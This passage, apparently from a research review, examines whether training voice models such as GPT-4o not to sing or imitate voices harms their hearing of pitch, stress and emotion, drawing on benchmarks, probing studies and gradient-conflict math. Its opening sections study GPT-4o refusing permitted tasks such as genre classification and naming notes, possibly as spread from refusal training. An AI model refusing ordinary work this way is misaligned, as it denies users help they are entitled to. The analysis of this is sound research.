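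Lin and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have trained GPT-4o not to judge whether audio is fake, although OpenAI's published restrictions do not include this. A developer could have good reason to do so, since people may rely on a wrong verdict. If OpenAI did, the refusals came from a separate ban and were not a side effect of the ban on copying voices.

### The listening skills that held up

GPT-4o outperformed Whisper-LLaMA and most of the other models on several tasks that depend on prosody, which involved accent, fluency, pronunciation and stress (the emphasis on one syllable of a word). Its relative improvement over Whisper-LLaMA on stress was nearly threefold.

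These comparisons partly test general knowledge. A model that recognizes the word "banana" can use general knowledge to place the stress on the second syllable, and GPT-4o probably has more of that knowledge than the small language model in Whisper-LLaMA. In another group of tasks, the models chose which of two recordings of English learners had better pronunciation, fluency or prosody. GPT-4o did better than guessing, but Lin and colleagues describe random guessing as roughly comparable on some tasks in this area.

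GPT-4o's emotion recognition was good for its time on some recordings and poor on others. On emotion in speech, it performed about as well as Qwen2-Audio and GAMA-IT, and better than the rest. It also recognized the emotion of songs better than all nine comparison systems, though the best of them scored only 13%. But on the benchmark from Liao and colleagues, where models had to choose among nine emotions in speech, GPT-4o was right 17% of the time with English instructions, compared with about 11% for guessing and 37% for the best model.

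The results on singing are the most relevant to a singing ban. GPT-4o outperformed every comparison system at transcribing Korean children's songs and at translating lyrics. Those tasks are mainly about words, but another task was to identify a singer's vocal technique, which the lyrics do not reveal. Only GPT-4o and Qwen2-Audio did better on it than both Whisper-LLaMA and random guessing. Qwen2-Audio was right only 15.5% of the time, so a system could beat most of the others without being very accurate. Still, GPT-4o was among the better systems at recognizing features of singing, even though it would not sing and had been trained not to reproduce copyrighted songs.

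### Were the music questions too hard?

Lin and colleagues think GPT-4o refused many of the music questions because they were too hard and it had learned to avoid misleading users with wrong answers. Alternatively, its training against reproducing copyrighted songs could have made it refuse harmless questions that resemble the forbidden requests. Each explanation may be right for some tasks.

GPT-4o refused some hard questions that have little to do with any ban. It often declined to count the individual speech sounds in a recording or to classify how a speaker forms a vowel or consonant, tasks on which most models did badly. It also refused some questions about animal and environmental sounds. Beat tracking fits the same pattern. None of the nine comparison systems gave a usable answer on the MARBLE version, so a refusal was arguably the best response available.

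GPT-4o usually answered when it had a recording of an instrument and a list of pitches to choose from, but often refused when it had to write out a whole sequence of pitches without options. Lin and colleagues see these as the same basic task at two levels of difficulty. However, the harder task also uses singing instead of instruments, and the singing itself could have prompted the refusals.

GPT-4o often refused to name the notes of songs from the same collection as the Korean children's songs whose lyrics it transcribed so well. A copyright rule should make a model at least as cautious about writing out lyrics as about naming pitches, so spread from that rule is an unlikely explanation for these refusals, and the difficulty of the task is a better one.

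The genre tasks are harder to explain this way. GPT-4o often refused the HEAR version, on which one comparison system reached 44%. Yet it beat all nine systems on the other two versions, where the best of them scored only 3% (MARBLE) and 16%. A typical refusal was "I can't analyze or classify the musical genre of audio files", which its results on the other versions contradict. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the tasks use different sets of genres and their scores don't measure difficulty on the same scale. GPT-4o could also have refused most of the MARBLE questions and still come first, since it needed to get only a little over 3% right.

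How often GPT-4o refused to estimate a speaker's distance from the microphone depended on the form of the question. It refused about 90% of the multiple-choice questions but far fewer of the open-ended ones, where it gave ranges such as 1.5 to 2 metres. The pattern for pitch was the reverse, with more refusals on the open-ended version. Lin and colleagues suggest that giving a range of distances let GPT-4o answer without claiming more precision than it had.

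MMAU provides the best evidence that GPT-4o does not generally avoid discussing music. The word search classed only 0.76% of GPT-4o's responses to the 10,000 questions as refusals, and the language model classed 1.38%. About a third of the questions concern music, so even if every refusal had been to a music question, GPT-4o would have answered about 96% of them. On the larger part of the benchmark, it got 54.7% of the music questions right, compared with 53.3% for Qwen2-Audio and 26.5% for guessing. Training against copyrighted songs therefore cannot have taught GPT-4o to refuse whenever it heard music.

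The CMM results fit the idea that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o to be careful about false claims. When a sound was absent, GPT-4o correctly said so 83.75% of the time, while the other models did so between 34.5% and 59% of the time. It recognized sounds that were present 89% of the time, slightly less often than most of the other models. It refused only 1% of the questions, which required just a yes or no.

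Difficulty explains the refusals about beats and pitch sequences better than spread does, but spread is more convincing for questions about voices. Neither explains the genre refusals well. These results don't link any refusal specifically to the ban on singing.

### Comparing early and released versions

OpenAI published one comparison of GPT-4o at two stages. The scores are the share of requests to identify a speaker that each version handled correctly.

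| Correct response | Early version | Released version |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse, because only the voice could identify the speaker | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Answer, for example by naming the source of a famous quotation | 0.70 | 0.83 |

The released version was better at both. The model became better at telling the two kinds of request apart, as models in other experiments did when their training included permitted requests that resembled banned ones. If the training had only made GPT-4o more reluctant to discuss speakers, the second score should have fallen. The released version still mishandled 17% of the requests it should have answered, and OpenAI acknowledged that it might wrongly refuse to identify a famous quotation.

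OpenAI also compared the two versions on questions about speakers' traits, some of which called for a refusal and others for a hedged answer. The share of correct responses rose from 0.60 to 0.84. That figure combines both kinds of question, so some of the remaining errors could be refusals to discuss an accent that the model could recognize.

Neither comparison measures whether GPT-4o's hearing changed. A model can identify the source of a famous quotation from a transcript, so the score could have risen from 0.70 to 0.83 even if GPT-4o had become worse at perceiving voices. The early version is also a poor stand-in for a model without safety training. It gave the correct refusal 83% of the time, which suggests that it had already learned to refuse some requests.

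Outside researchers' results have the same gap, because they all describe GPT-4o after safety training. Suppose the model could originally tell major from minor chords 80% of the time, and the training reduced this to 60%. If it then refused nearly every question about chords, the published results would look the same as if the skill had stayed at 80% or had never been better than guessing.

Good results are ambiguous for the same reason. GPT-4o heard stress and vocal technique better than most of its rivals, but it might have done even better before the safety training. Its correct answers about voices rule out a complete loss of the ability to tell speakers apart, but not a modest decline. Measuring a decline would require running the same listening tests on a version from before the safety training, and OpenAI has not released one.

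## How well voice models hear pitch and prosody

A singing ban can damage a voice model's ability to hear pitch only if the model has that ability. In tests from 2025 and 2026, some models heard pitch well enough for such damage to be possible, but scores depended heavily on the task and on how the tester asked the question.

### Naming and comparing notes

*PitchBench* (Liessens Dujardin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five voice models on 28 pitch tasks at three levels. At the first level, the model names a single note that fills the whole recording. The second level involves sequences, chords, and disturbances such as background noise. At the third, the model must follow one melody while others play at the same time. The researchers knew the correct answers exactly because they generated the notes by computer, using 19 sounds that ranged from a pure tone to imitations of a piano, a violin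 and a voice.

Most tasks give no credit for a neighbouring note or for the right note in the wrong octave. When the answer is a note, however, the model answers once with a letter and octave (A4), once with a number from the MIDI system for electronic instruments (69), and once with a frequency (440 hertz), and only one of these has to be correct. The overall score is the average over all 28 tasks.

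Two specialised pitch-detection tools averaged 73.2% and 75.2%. Alibaba's Qwen-3.5 Omni Plus was the best voice model at 53.9%, followed by the smaller Omni Flash at 39.8%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 19.8%, Nvidia's Audio Flamingo Next 18.7%, and Gemini 3 Flash 15.7%. The table shows scores on some of the individual tasks, with Basic Pitch, the better of the specialised tools, for comparison.

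| Task | Qwen-3.5 Omni Plus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Audio Flamingo Next | Basic Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a single note | 91.6% | 14.9% | 36.0% | 98.7% |
| Say which of two notes is higher | 72.7% | 71.2% | 51.5% | 81.8% |
| Write down a sequence of notes | 86.5% | 18.2% | 14.3% | 99.6% |
| Rank notes from lowest to highest | 20.0% | 5.0% | 4.2% | 67.5% |
| Name the interval between successive notes | 15.7% | 19.5% | 3.8% | 97.5% |
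| Name all the notes in a chord | 12.0% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 61.0% |

Qwen-3.5 Omni Plus names single notes nearly as well as the specialised tools, so a ban could noticeably reduce its accuracy on that task. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually names them wrong, yet the two models score almost the same at saying which of two notes is higher. Guessing on that second task would give about 50%. Audio Flamingo Next and Gemini 3 Flash scored 51.5% and 50.0% on it, so a ban could hardly lower their scores. One specialised tool got 98.5% of the recordings right, so they were not too hard.

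Qwen's scores are also odd because the model writes down sequences of notes well but rarely ranks notes or names the interval between them correctly. Anyone who had written down the notes could work out both answers from them. The tasks use different recordings, and ranking earns no partial credit, so the scores are not directly comparable. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that the model often fails to use pitches it has heard.

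Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy on the same 130 target notes rose from 13.8% to 58.5% when it first heard another note and was told its name. Many human musicians also need a reference note before they can name another, so Gemini may hear the distance between notes better than their absolute pitch. But this explanation doesn't fit well with its 19.5% score on naming intervals, which requires much the same comparison. Audio Flamingo Next got worse with a reference note, falling from 36.2% to 13.8%.

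### How the question changes the score

Part of the difference between these models comes from the answer format. Liessens Dujardin and colleagues tested them on 42 recordings of single notes, first with an open question and then with five possible answers. With the five options, Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy rose from 7.1% to an average of 58.7%, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 2.4% to 38.1%. Qwen-3.5 Omni Plus barely changed, going from 90.5% to 91.3%.

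A model got credit if it chose the right one of five options in any of the three notations. Guessing independently each time would earn credit in about 49% of cases (1 − 0.8³), compared with 20% for a single guess. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 58.7%, may have some information about pitch that it cannot express in an open answer, but much of the increase could be luck.

Scores also depend on the notation a model answers in. On 3,782 recordings from the tasks that require naming notes, Qwen-3.5 Omni Plus averaged 74.0% when it answered in letters, 45.0% in MIDI numbers and 33.8% in hertz. Audio Flamingo Next did best in MIDI numbers, with 23.5%, and scored 7.8% in letters. A test in letters alone would show Qwen scoring more than nine times as high as Audio Flamingo Next, while a test in MIDI numbers alone would show it scoring about twice as high.

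Some answers seem to depend more on text than on sound. When Gemini 3 Flash named single notes by letter, 74% of its answers within the tested range were A4, the common orchestral tuning note. When it answered in hertz, the figure was 78%. The researchers suggest that the models learned such preferences from language. A4 at 440 hertz is probably the pitch mentioned most often in writing.

A prompt's wording can also change a model's score. The researchers tried 30 prompts on the same 183 recordings, from "This note is..." to detailed instructions for formatting the answer. Qwen-3.5 Omni Plus averaged 41.1% across them, with a standard deviation of 31 percentage points. The prompts also differed in the notation they requested, so wording alone does not explain all of the variation. But if a developer changed a model's weights and its accuracy on one prompt fell by 20 points, the model might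 only have become worse at following that prompt.

Audio Flamingo Next seems to have learned to name notes in recordings like those it was trained on, rather than to hear pitch in general. It correctly named 59.5% of four-second notes, but only 19.0% of one-second notes and 28.6% of fifteen-second notes. Nvidia had trained it partly on NSynth, a collection of single notes in four-second clips. Earlier benchmarks, including AirBench, also took their pitch questions from NSynth, so their scores could easily overstate how well such a model hears pitch.

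Even the best model, Qwen-3.5 Omni Plus, did much worse when notes were very short or played over other sounds. It correctly named 90.5% of notes in clean recordings, but 26.2% over white noise and 2.4% over the sound of bells. It named 64.3% of notes that lasted a quarter of a second and 4.8% of those that lasted a twentieth of a second. All of these tests used synthetic notes, and notes from real instruments and singers may be harder to name.

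### Pitch in the encoder but not in the answer

A wrong answer about pitch does not show where in the model the problem lies. *SonicBench* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) investigated this with much easier questions. It tested 36 systems on twelve basic properties of sound, including pitch, loudness and duration. For each property, the system either judged one sound, for instance as high or low, or compared two. The differences were far larger than the smallest ones people can hear.

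Three human listeners answered 93% of the pitch questions correctly. Qwen3-Omni reached 87%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 77%, and a June 2025 version of GPT-4o's audio model 71%. Many other models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4o was trained not to reproduce copyrighted songs but could still answer simple questions about pitch better than chance, which adds to the evidence from its refusals.

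People got all the comparisons right but only 87% of the judgements about single sounds. Qwen3-Omni did better on single sounds (90%) than on comparisons (83%). A test that only covers whether a single note is high or low could therefore miss a weakness in comparing two notes.

Sun and colleagues used probes to find out where voice models lose pitch information. Probes are small classifiers trained to predict an answer directly from a model's internal activity. The researchers froze the weights of the audio encoders from eight systems and trained a probe on each encoder's output, using half the recordings for training and the other half for testing.

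The encoders often held information that the full models did not use. A probe on the encoder of Qwen2-Audio, an older Alibaba model, distinguished high from low sounds 96% of the time, while the full model was right 52% of the time. For Step-Audio 2 mini, the figures were 92% and 57%. Qwen3-Omni had almost no gap, with 94% for the probe and 90% for the model.

The probes had an advantage because the researchers trained them on the exact question they had to answer. Their success shows that the encoder's output contains the information, but not that the rest of the model can use it. The probes did much worse on comparisons, where the one for Qwen3-Omni was right 58% of the time, compared with 83% for the complete model. The probe averages its input over the whole recording, which probably obscures which sound came first. A low probe score is therefore weak evidence that an encoder has lost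 the information.

Further training may have improved one pitch skill in Qwen2-Audio's encoder and weakened another. The encoder began as a copy of the one in Whisper, OpenAI's transcription model, and Alibaba then trained it further. Probes of Alibaba's version were more accurate than probes of the original on single sounds (96% versus 86%) but less accurate on comparisons (60% versus 74%). Each probe had only 50 test recordings, so these differences amount to five and seven recordings.

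A singing ban cannot explain the gap in Qwen2-Audio, because that model outputs only text and cannot sing. A model can encode information without using it simply because it was never trained to use it.

### Stress, intonation and emotion

Prosody shows a similar pattern. In *Represented but Ignored*, Peng and Nuchged (2026) tested four voice models on recordings with identical or nearly identical wording but different delivery. In one set, speakers said a sentence as either a question or a statement. In two others, they expressed different emotions. Peng and Nuchged looked for these distinctions at several stages, from the audio encoder to the last parts of the language model, and then checked whether the models' answers reflected them.

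The researchers also estimated how well each model could do if it recognized the delivery perfectly. They gave it a transcript alone, then a transcript with a written description of the delivery, and finally the recording. At telling questions from statements, three of the models improved on their transcript-only results, but only 30% to 36% as much with the recording as with the written description. The fourth, DeSTA2.5-Audio, gained nothing from the recording. It labeled every recording a statement, even though its internal activity separated the questions from the statements perfectly.

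Peng and Nuchged analysed eleven combinations of model and recordings. In seven, the model represented the right category late in its processing but used it only partly or not at all in its answers. They then changed the models' internal activity to test whether this signal could influence the answers. Pushing Qwen2.5-Omni's activity towards "angry" raised the share of angry recordings it recognised from 36.6% to 100%. A strong enough push also made models misclassify some recordings from the opposite category, so the change biased the answers instead of repairing the skill.

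In one model, Microsoft's Phi-4-multimodal, the encoder did fail to pass on much of the emotion. On one of the emotion sets, probes on its encoder never exceeded 52%, compared with about 72% for the other three models. Without the probes, this failure would have looked much like the others. Better instructions or a different way of answering would probably not help Phi-4 much, because the information was mostly missing from the encoder's output.

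Using prosody well also requires understanding what it implies. *StressTest* (Yosha, Maimon and Adi, 2025) tests this with spoken sentences whose meaning depends on which word is stressed. In one example, "I didn't take your book", stress on "I" suggests that somebody else took it, while stress on "book" suggests that the speaker took something else. When choosing between two possible meanings, people were correct 92.6% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 77.5%, and GPT-4o's audio model 68.8%. Qwen2-Audio got 53.2%, little better than guessing.

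GPT-4o did well on word stress in the Taiwan study, where general knowledge could help it, but general knowledge can't determine sentence stress, which depends on the speaker's intention. The text version of GPT-4o scored 86.2% when given the transcript with the stressed words marked. So most of the audio model's errors probably came from missing the stress or not using it, rather than from misunderstanding what it implied.

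Yosha and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2-Audio on about 17,000 clips of synthetic speech with varied stress. Its score rose from 53.2% to 86.2%, above every other voice model they tested, and it did equally well on a second set of recordings by other speakers. A fairly small amount of training made more difference than the choice between leading models. If a developer's fine-tuning to enforce a ban also included listening tasks, the model could get better at hearing prosody.

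### Recognising a voice cue and acting on it

Users often notice whether a model takes the voice into account without being asked. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with requests that are harmless in writing but call for a different response because of how the speaker sounds, such as a child asking how to use a power drill. The researchers first reminded each model that the right response might depend on the voice. Separately, they asked it directly about the cue, for instance whether the speaker was a child or an adult. The table shows how often models answered the direct questions correctly.

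| Cue | People | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3-Omni | GPT-4o Audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child's voice | 98.5% | 83.1% | 90.0% | 57.5% |
| Angry delivery | 91.2% | 64.3% | 44.0% | 26.7% |
| Slurred speech | 98.0% | 92.5% | 61.2% | 92.8% |
| Native or non-native accent | 98.5% | 90.0% | 82.0% | 80.5% |

GPT-4o did well on accents, which OpenAI allows it to discuss with some hedging, and badly on anger. The scores do not separate refusals from wrong answers, so they cannot show whether OpenAI's rules about speakers caused the difference. Anger was also the cue that people recognised least often, and Qwen3-Omni did poorly on it too. GPT-4o did not avoid all judgements about how a speaker sounds, since it did well on slurred speech.

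Recognising a cue rarely led to a suitable response. Qwen3-Omni identified 90.0% of the children when asked, but took the child's voice into account in only 0.5% of its replies to the original requests, and GPT-4o never did. Gemini 3 Pro did so in 39.5% of its replies, and in 85.0% when the request stated in writing that the speaker was a child. Gemini could therefore usually produce a suitable response, but often didn't when the voice was the only cue.

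For anger, however, Gemini 3 Pro responded appropriately only 32% of the time even with a written description of the speaker's agitation, so much of the problem lay in choosing a response rather than in hearing the anger. Some weaker models, though, also failed the direct questions. Kimi-Audio identified a child's voice in 1.3% of cases, far below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers, so it must nearly always have said "adult" or given no usable answer.

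These results make it harder to blame a ban when a model seems insensitive to tone. A model may answer an upset user in a flat, cheerful way because it failed to detect the emotion, detected it but did not use it, or lacks the skill to respond to an upset person. All three happen in models with no known ban on discussing emotion.

### Why a ranking of models cannot isolate a ban

Alibaba, which makes the best model in *PitchBench*, allows voice cloning, and its *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) presents cloning from a user's sample as a feature. The model's successor keeps the feature, and *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026) reports that the newer model clones voices better than two competing systems. One could conclude that Qwen hears pitch well because Alibaba lets it imitate voices, and that Gemini hears pitch badly because of restrictions on what it may produce.

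The scores do not support that conclusion. Alibaba's Qwen-3.5 Omni Plus and Omni Flash belong to the same series, yet their averages differ by 14 points. Models from different makers also differ in size, in their encoders, and in how much music they heard during training. Alibaba trained its encoder on 40 million hours of audio, and Nvidia's use of NSynth clearly affected Audio Flamingo Next's scores. *PitchBench* also does not record which of the five models had been trained to refuse singing or voice copying, and a model that is allowed to copy voices is not necessarily allowed to sing.

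Qwen-3.5 Omni Plus and Gemini 3.1 Pro are 34 points apart, and a change of notation moves Qwen's score on naming notes by up to 40 points. If a singing ban lowered a model's average by five points, the effect would be too small to detect among such differences, though testing the same model before and after the ban could reveal it.

The design of Qwen3.5-Omni is another reason for caution. One part, the Thinker, takes in sound and writes text, and another, the Talker, produces the speech. A singing ban trained into the Talker alone would leave the Thinker's ability to name notes intact, but in a single-network model such as GPT-Live, a ban could weaken that ability.

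## How producing and recognising sound can interfere in shared weights

In a single-network model such as GPT-Live, training the model not to sing damages its hearing only if that training changes weights used for hearing in a harmful direction.

### The weights that do both jobs

The audio encoder handles only incoming sound and the decoder only outgoing sound, so most of the weights used for both are in the large network between them.

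*LongCat-Next* (2026) describes a model that shares more between recognising and producing sound than most models do. It turns sound into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary. The developers trained this vocabulary so that a language model could answer questions about a recording from its tokens and a decoder could rebuild the sound from the same tokens. The main network takes audio tokens as input when it processes sound and predicts them when it produces speech. If a singing ban altered how the network represents the tokens common in melodies, it could also change how the network interprets a melody played by a user. A separate output module fills in the details of each sound, and a ban trained into that module alone would not affect written answers about music.

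Freezing the encoder, as Yang, Qu and colleagues did in their refusal training, protects only the encoder, and it can also limit what the training achieves. *Continual Adaptation for Pacific Indigenous Speech Recognition* (2026) adapted a speech recogniser to new languages and then checked its English. The model got 18.27% of English words wrong after training only the decoder, which writes the text, and 31.26% wrong after training only the encoder. But the decoder-only version also learned less of the new language, getting 34.68% of characters wrong in Lelepa, compared with 29.87% for the encoder-only version. A singing ban probably requires less change to the encoder than a new language does, because the model has to change what it produces, not what it can hear.

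### How one training step can harm another skill

Training reduces a loss, a number that is high when the model does badly on its training examples. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. To reduce the loss, the training program moves the weights a little in the direction opposite to the gradient.

Let b be the gradient of the ban's loss, which is high when the model sings on request, and let n be the gradient of a neighbouring skill's loss, measured on questions such as which of two notes is higher. A training step of size h changes each weight by −h times its entry in b. Each of those changes alters the neighbour's loss by about the size of the change times the matching entry in n. Adding up the effects over all the weights gives

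change in the neighbour's loss ≈ −h(n·b),

where n·b is the sum of the products of matching entries. If n·b is positive, training the ban also improves the neighbour. If it is zero, the neighbour stays the same, at least approximately. If it is negative, the neighbour gets worse.

If a model has only two weights, with b = (1, 0), n = (−0.6, 0.8) and h = 0.1, the ban's training lowers the first weight by 0.1 and leaves the second unchanged. Lowering the first weight makes hearing worse, because the first component of n is negative. Since n·b is −0.6, this change raises the neighbour's loss by 0.06 while lowering the ban's own loss by 0.1.

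If the first weight belonged to a separate speaking module that plays no part in written answers about notes, its entry in n would be zero, and so would n·b. Freezing the encoder stops the ban from changing the encoder's weights, so they add nothing to n·b. The weights in the shared network still contribute, and their contribution can be negative.

A developer who cannot separate the weights can try to remove the conflict from each step. This means subtracting from b the part that points against n, which mathematicians call projection:

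b′ = b − (n·b ÷ n·n) n = (1, 0) + 0.6 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, 0.48).

Now n·b′ is −0.384 + 0.384 = 0, so the step doesn't harm the neighbour, to a first approximation. However, the ban's loss falls by only h(b·b′) = 0.064 per step instead of 0.1, which is 64% of the original rate. Stronger conflicts slow it further. Both gradients in the example have length 1, so n·b is the cosine of the angle between them, and the fraction of the original rate that remains is 1 minus the square of that cosine. This is 19% at a cosine of −0.9 and zero at −1, where the ban and the neighbour require exactly opposite changes.

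Yu and colleagues proposed this kind of correction in 2020 and called it gradient surgery. According to *Beyond Layers* (2026), most remedies for conflict in models that both interpret and generate images have used separate weights or adjusted updates.

### What the estimate leaves out

The formula assumes that the neighbour's loss changes linearly, which is accurate only for very small steps because real losses curve. If the neighbour's loss in the example had a curvature of 10 in every direction, even the corrected step would raise it by about ½ × 10 × 0.1² × 0.64 = 0.032. The uncorrected step would raise it by 0.11, so the correction would prevent most of the increase but not all of it.

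Both gradients also change over the thousands of steps in training, so a correction computed at the start soon goes out of date. Most training programs rescale the step for each weight separately, which can turn a corrected step back towards the conflict. The correction protects only what n measures, so if a developer computes n from questions about piano notes, it doesn't protect the model's ability to recognise emotion in sound.

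A rise in loss does not necessarily mean more wrong answers. A model asked which of two notes is higher may give the correct answer slightly less probability and still get every question right if that probability was high to begin with. If it only narrowly favoured the correct answer on many pairs, it could start to get those wrong.

Conflict may also be too small to matter. *Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding–Generation Trade-off?* (2026) tested this in models that both interpret and generate images by removing a chosen share of the conflict between the two gradients at every step. Removing all of it lowered the model's combined score by 0.002, well within the 0.037 spread between training runs that differed only in their random seed. There was little to remove, because the average conflict was only 0.005 on a cosine-based scale, compared with 0.6 in the example above.

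*Uni-X* (2025) treats conflict between text and images as a more serious problem, and reduces it by giving each its own layers at both ends of the network. It reports low conflict between tasks that tend to help each other, such as programming and mathematics. The two results are compatible if conflict matters in some models and is negligible in others. Nobody seems to have measured conflict between singing and hearing pitch, so we don't know whether it would matter for a singing ban.

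### Testing projection on dangerous knowledge

Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, used projection on a text version of the problem, to remove hazardous cybersecurity knowledge while keeping legitimate expertise that shares its vocabulary and concepts. The method records a model's internal activity on harmless questions that closely resemble hazardous ones and finds the directions that account for 95% of it. It then removes those directions from the weight change, so the change has no effect on activity that lies entirely within them, whatever the size of the step. This is a stronger guarantee than correcting gradients provides, though it does not cover the remaining 5%.

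Despite this protection, there was plenty of room for unlearning, because the harmless questions took up only 8% of the available dimensions on average in the last quarter of the layers, where Ronchetti made the changes. The table shows the results for four models that Ronchetti trained this way to do badly on hazardous text. Guessing would score about 25% on both multiple-choice tests.

| Model | Hazardous requests answered | Hazardous knowledge, multiple choice | General knowledge, multiple choice |
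|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.5% → 3.9% | 49.3% → 48.0% | 73.9% → 72.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 30.6% → 23.3% | 41.1% → 40.6% | 57.1% → 56.3% |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 78.0% → 66.9% | 38.4% → 28.1% | 52.4% → 32.3% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 98.8% → 99.6% | 42.7% → 42.1% | 58.0% → 58.2% |

All four models still answered at least 99.8% of the matched harmless questions, but this does not show that projection protected anything. The measure counts any answer, right or wrong. Granite kept answering even though its general-knowledge score fell by 20 points, most of the way to chance level. Ronchetti also trained a version of Qwen without projection, and its answer rate on the harmless questions did not fall either.

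The method also removed little knowledge from Qwen, which refused far more hazardous requests but could still pick out nearly as many correct answers. In Granite, hazardous and general knowledge declined together. Ronchetti concludes that the training mainly steered models towards refusals they already tended to give. SmolLM3, which almost never refused beforehand, did not start to. A developer who used projection to protect pitch hearing from a singing ban would have to check that the model's answers about pitch were correct, because a model can keep answering after it has stopped getting the answers right.

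### What adding image generation does to image understanding

Researchers have studied the relation between producing and recognising more thoroughly for images than for sound. *UniG2U-Bench* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models that can generate images understand them better. The researchers collected 3,000 questions, including geometry problems, charts, mazes and visual illusions, and compared each image-generating model with the understanding-only model it was based on, or with the closest available substitute.

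Adding generation usually went with worse understanding. When the models answered without first drawing anything, 13 of 17 scored below their comparison model. OmniGen2 lost 2.5 points and Emu3 lost 4.6. MammothModa2 lost 7.8, partly because its geometry score fell from 39% to zero, which could be a problem with how it gave its answers. The published scores for JavisGPT and TokenFlow-XL are identical in every category, so at least one of the 13 declines may be a copying error.

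Four models improved, by 1.5 to 4.0 points, but several of them had only loosely matched comparison models. BAGEL, for instance, was built from a text model, and Wen and colleagues compared it with LLaVA-OneVision, a separate image model. Show-o2 scored lower than its comparison model overall but higher on a group of spatial and illusion tasks, at 22.4% against 17.4%. Wen and colleagues suggest that learning to generate images gives a model a better grasp of shape and space.

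They attribute the overall decline to interference between the two objectives. They reject forgetting as the cause because the models were still trained on understanding tasks, but training on some of these tasks does not prevent a model from forgetting others. The image-generating models also differ from their comparison models in training data, which could explain the decline. A fair test would give two copies of a model the same training, except that only one learns to generate images.

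Comparisons closer to that ideal are less discouraging. In *LongCat-Next*, a model trained on both tasks had an understanding loss within 0.006 of an understanding-only model's. *HiUni* (2026) used the same recipe to train a fully shared network and one with separate branches for understanding and generation. Separate branches helped generation, but the shared network could still do both. In *UniMore* (2026), training BAGEL further on generation alone raised its scores on all three reported understanding tests, although the baseline scores came from another group's evaluation.

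### Training the same models further

In *Continual Adaptation Across Modalities*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) further trained four models that interpret and generate images. In one experiment, the models were trained on seven understanding tasks in a row, such as answering questions about medical images and driving scenes. By the end, they had lost an average of 4.7 to 10.4 points on the tasks they had learned along the way. In another experiment, the models learned to draw 19 particular subjects, one after another, from six to ten pictures each. After all 19, a score for how well pictures of the first subject matched the request had fallen by 84% to 90%.

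These are the study's most dramatic numbers, but they measure only how much each skill, understanding or drawing, declined because of later tasks of the same kind. To measure interference between producing and recognising, Wang, Chen and colleagues also tested understanding after the models had learned to draw the new subjects.

| Model | Parts shared by understanding and generation | Average loss in understanding |
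|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | The whole network | 3.6 points |
| OmniDiffusion | The whole network | 2.4 points |
| Janus-Pro | The main network, but not the image encoders | Almost none |
| BAGEL | Some parts, but not those the training changed | None |

BAGEL's result follows from its design, because training changed only weights that it does not use for understanding. Janus-Pro's result is more informative, because its drawing lessons did change the shared network, with about as many trainable weights as in Chameleon. It still lost almost nothing and improved on some tasks. Shared weights therefore make interference possible but not inevitable, as the formula predicts. The design of the network may not explain the whole difference between Janus-Pro and Chameleon, because their training settings also differed. Chameleon's step size was three times Janus-Pro's, although it took a tenth as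 many steps per subject.

In both studies the models learned to generate more, so neither shows that suppressing generation harms recognition. A ban trains a model to generate less, and the formula suggests that this could reverse the sign of the effect. If training a model to sing slightly worsens its hearing, a step in exactly the opposite direction would slightly improve it. By this reasoning, a developer planning a ban should worry about the gains on spatial tasks in *UniG2U-Bench* rather than the declines, because a skill that benefits from generation could suffer when generation is suppressed. Recognising pitch might be such a skill, since singing in tune requires a precise representation of notes.

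Training a model to refuse to sing does not simply reverse the training that taught it to sing. The weights have changed since then, and teaching a model to say "I can't sing" is a different task from making it bad at singing. Deliberately removing one visual concept from an image generator is a closer parallel to unlearning a song, and it can damage similar concepts. However, it does not test recognition in a network that uses the same weights to produce and recognise sound.

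### The evidence from speech models

The best-matched speech experiment, in *Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining* (2025), compares training on a mixture of speech and text with and without the task of predicting the speech tokens. Without that task, the model learned from speech only as input and became significantly better at answering spoken questions, reaching 51.8%. The researchers see a conflict between audio and text in small models. However, the test measures understanding of spoken words, so a model can do well on it while hearing pitch badly.

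*Hierarchical Acoustic-Semantic Modeling* (2026) measures such influences directly in a model that listens and speaks at the same time, as GPT-Live does. With fully shared weights, training on the text task harmed the speech task, with an influence score of −0.129, but training on speech helped text, with a score of +0.312. With partly separate weights, both scores were positive, at +0.205 and +0.773. The formula doesn't explain the opposite signs in the fully shared version. The product n·b is the same whichever skill comes first, so to a first approximation two skills should either help each other or harm each other. Something the formula leaves out, such as curvature or changes over the course of training, must have produced the difference.

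Developers of speech models describe similar difficulties. *HoliTok* (2026) reports that training one model both to transcribe and to speak is substantially harder than training a separate model for each task. *Ming-UniAudio* (2025) warns that training all of a model's weights can make its representations drift and leave it better at one task than the other. Neither paper compares how well a model recognises sound before and after its developers suppress an output.

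Fine-tuning on one listening skill can damage another even when no speech output is involved. *VocalGrad* (Ryu and Yanaka, 2026) tested whether models could tell if a property of a short speech clip, such as pitch or volume, rose or fell. People answered 94.4% of the questions correctly, while the best model, Kimi-Audio, got 51.8%, barely better than guessing. After fine-tuning on pitch, Kimi-Audio answered 98.7% of the pitch questions correctly, but its score for recognising emotions in conversation, which weights every emotion equally, fell from 41.3 to 34.2. Fine-tuning on volume instead lowered that score to 37.7.

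Pitch carries much of the emotion in a voice, so a model that detects pitch better might also recognise emotion better. Ryu and Yanaka's training may have disturbed the weights that connect sound to emotion, or thousands of one-word answers may have made Kimi-Audio worse at answering other kinds of question. Their other results show how hard it is to tell which. Some fine-tuned models scored far below 50% on properties they had not been trained on, so they could detect the change but named the wrong direction. After a model was fine-tuned on pitch, a probe could read changes in speaking speed almost perfectly from its last layer, but the model's answers did not always show that improvement.

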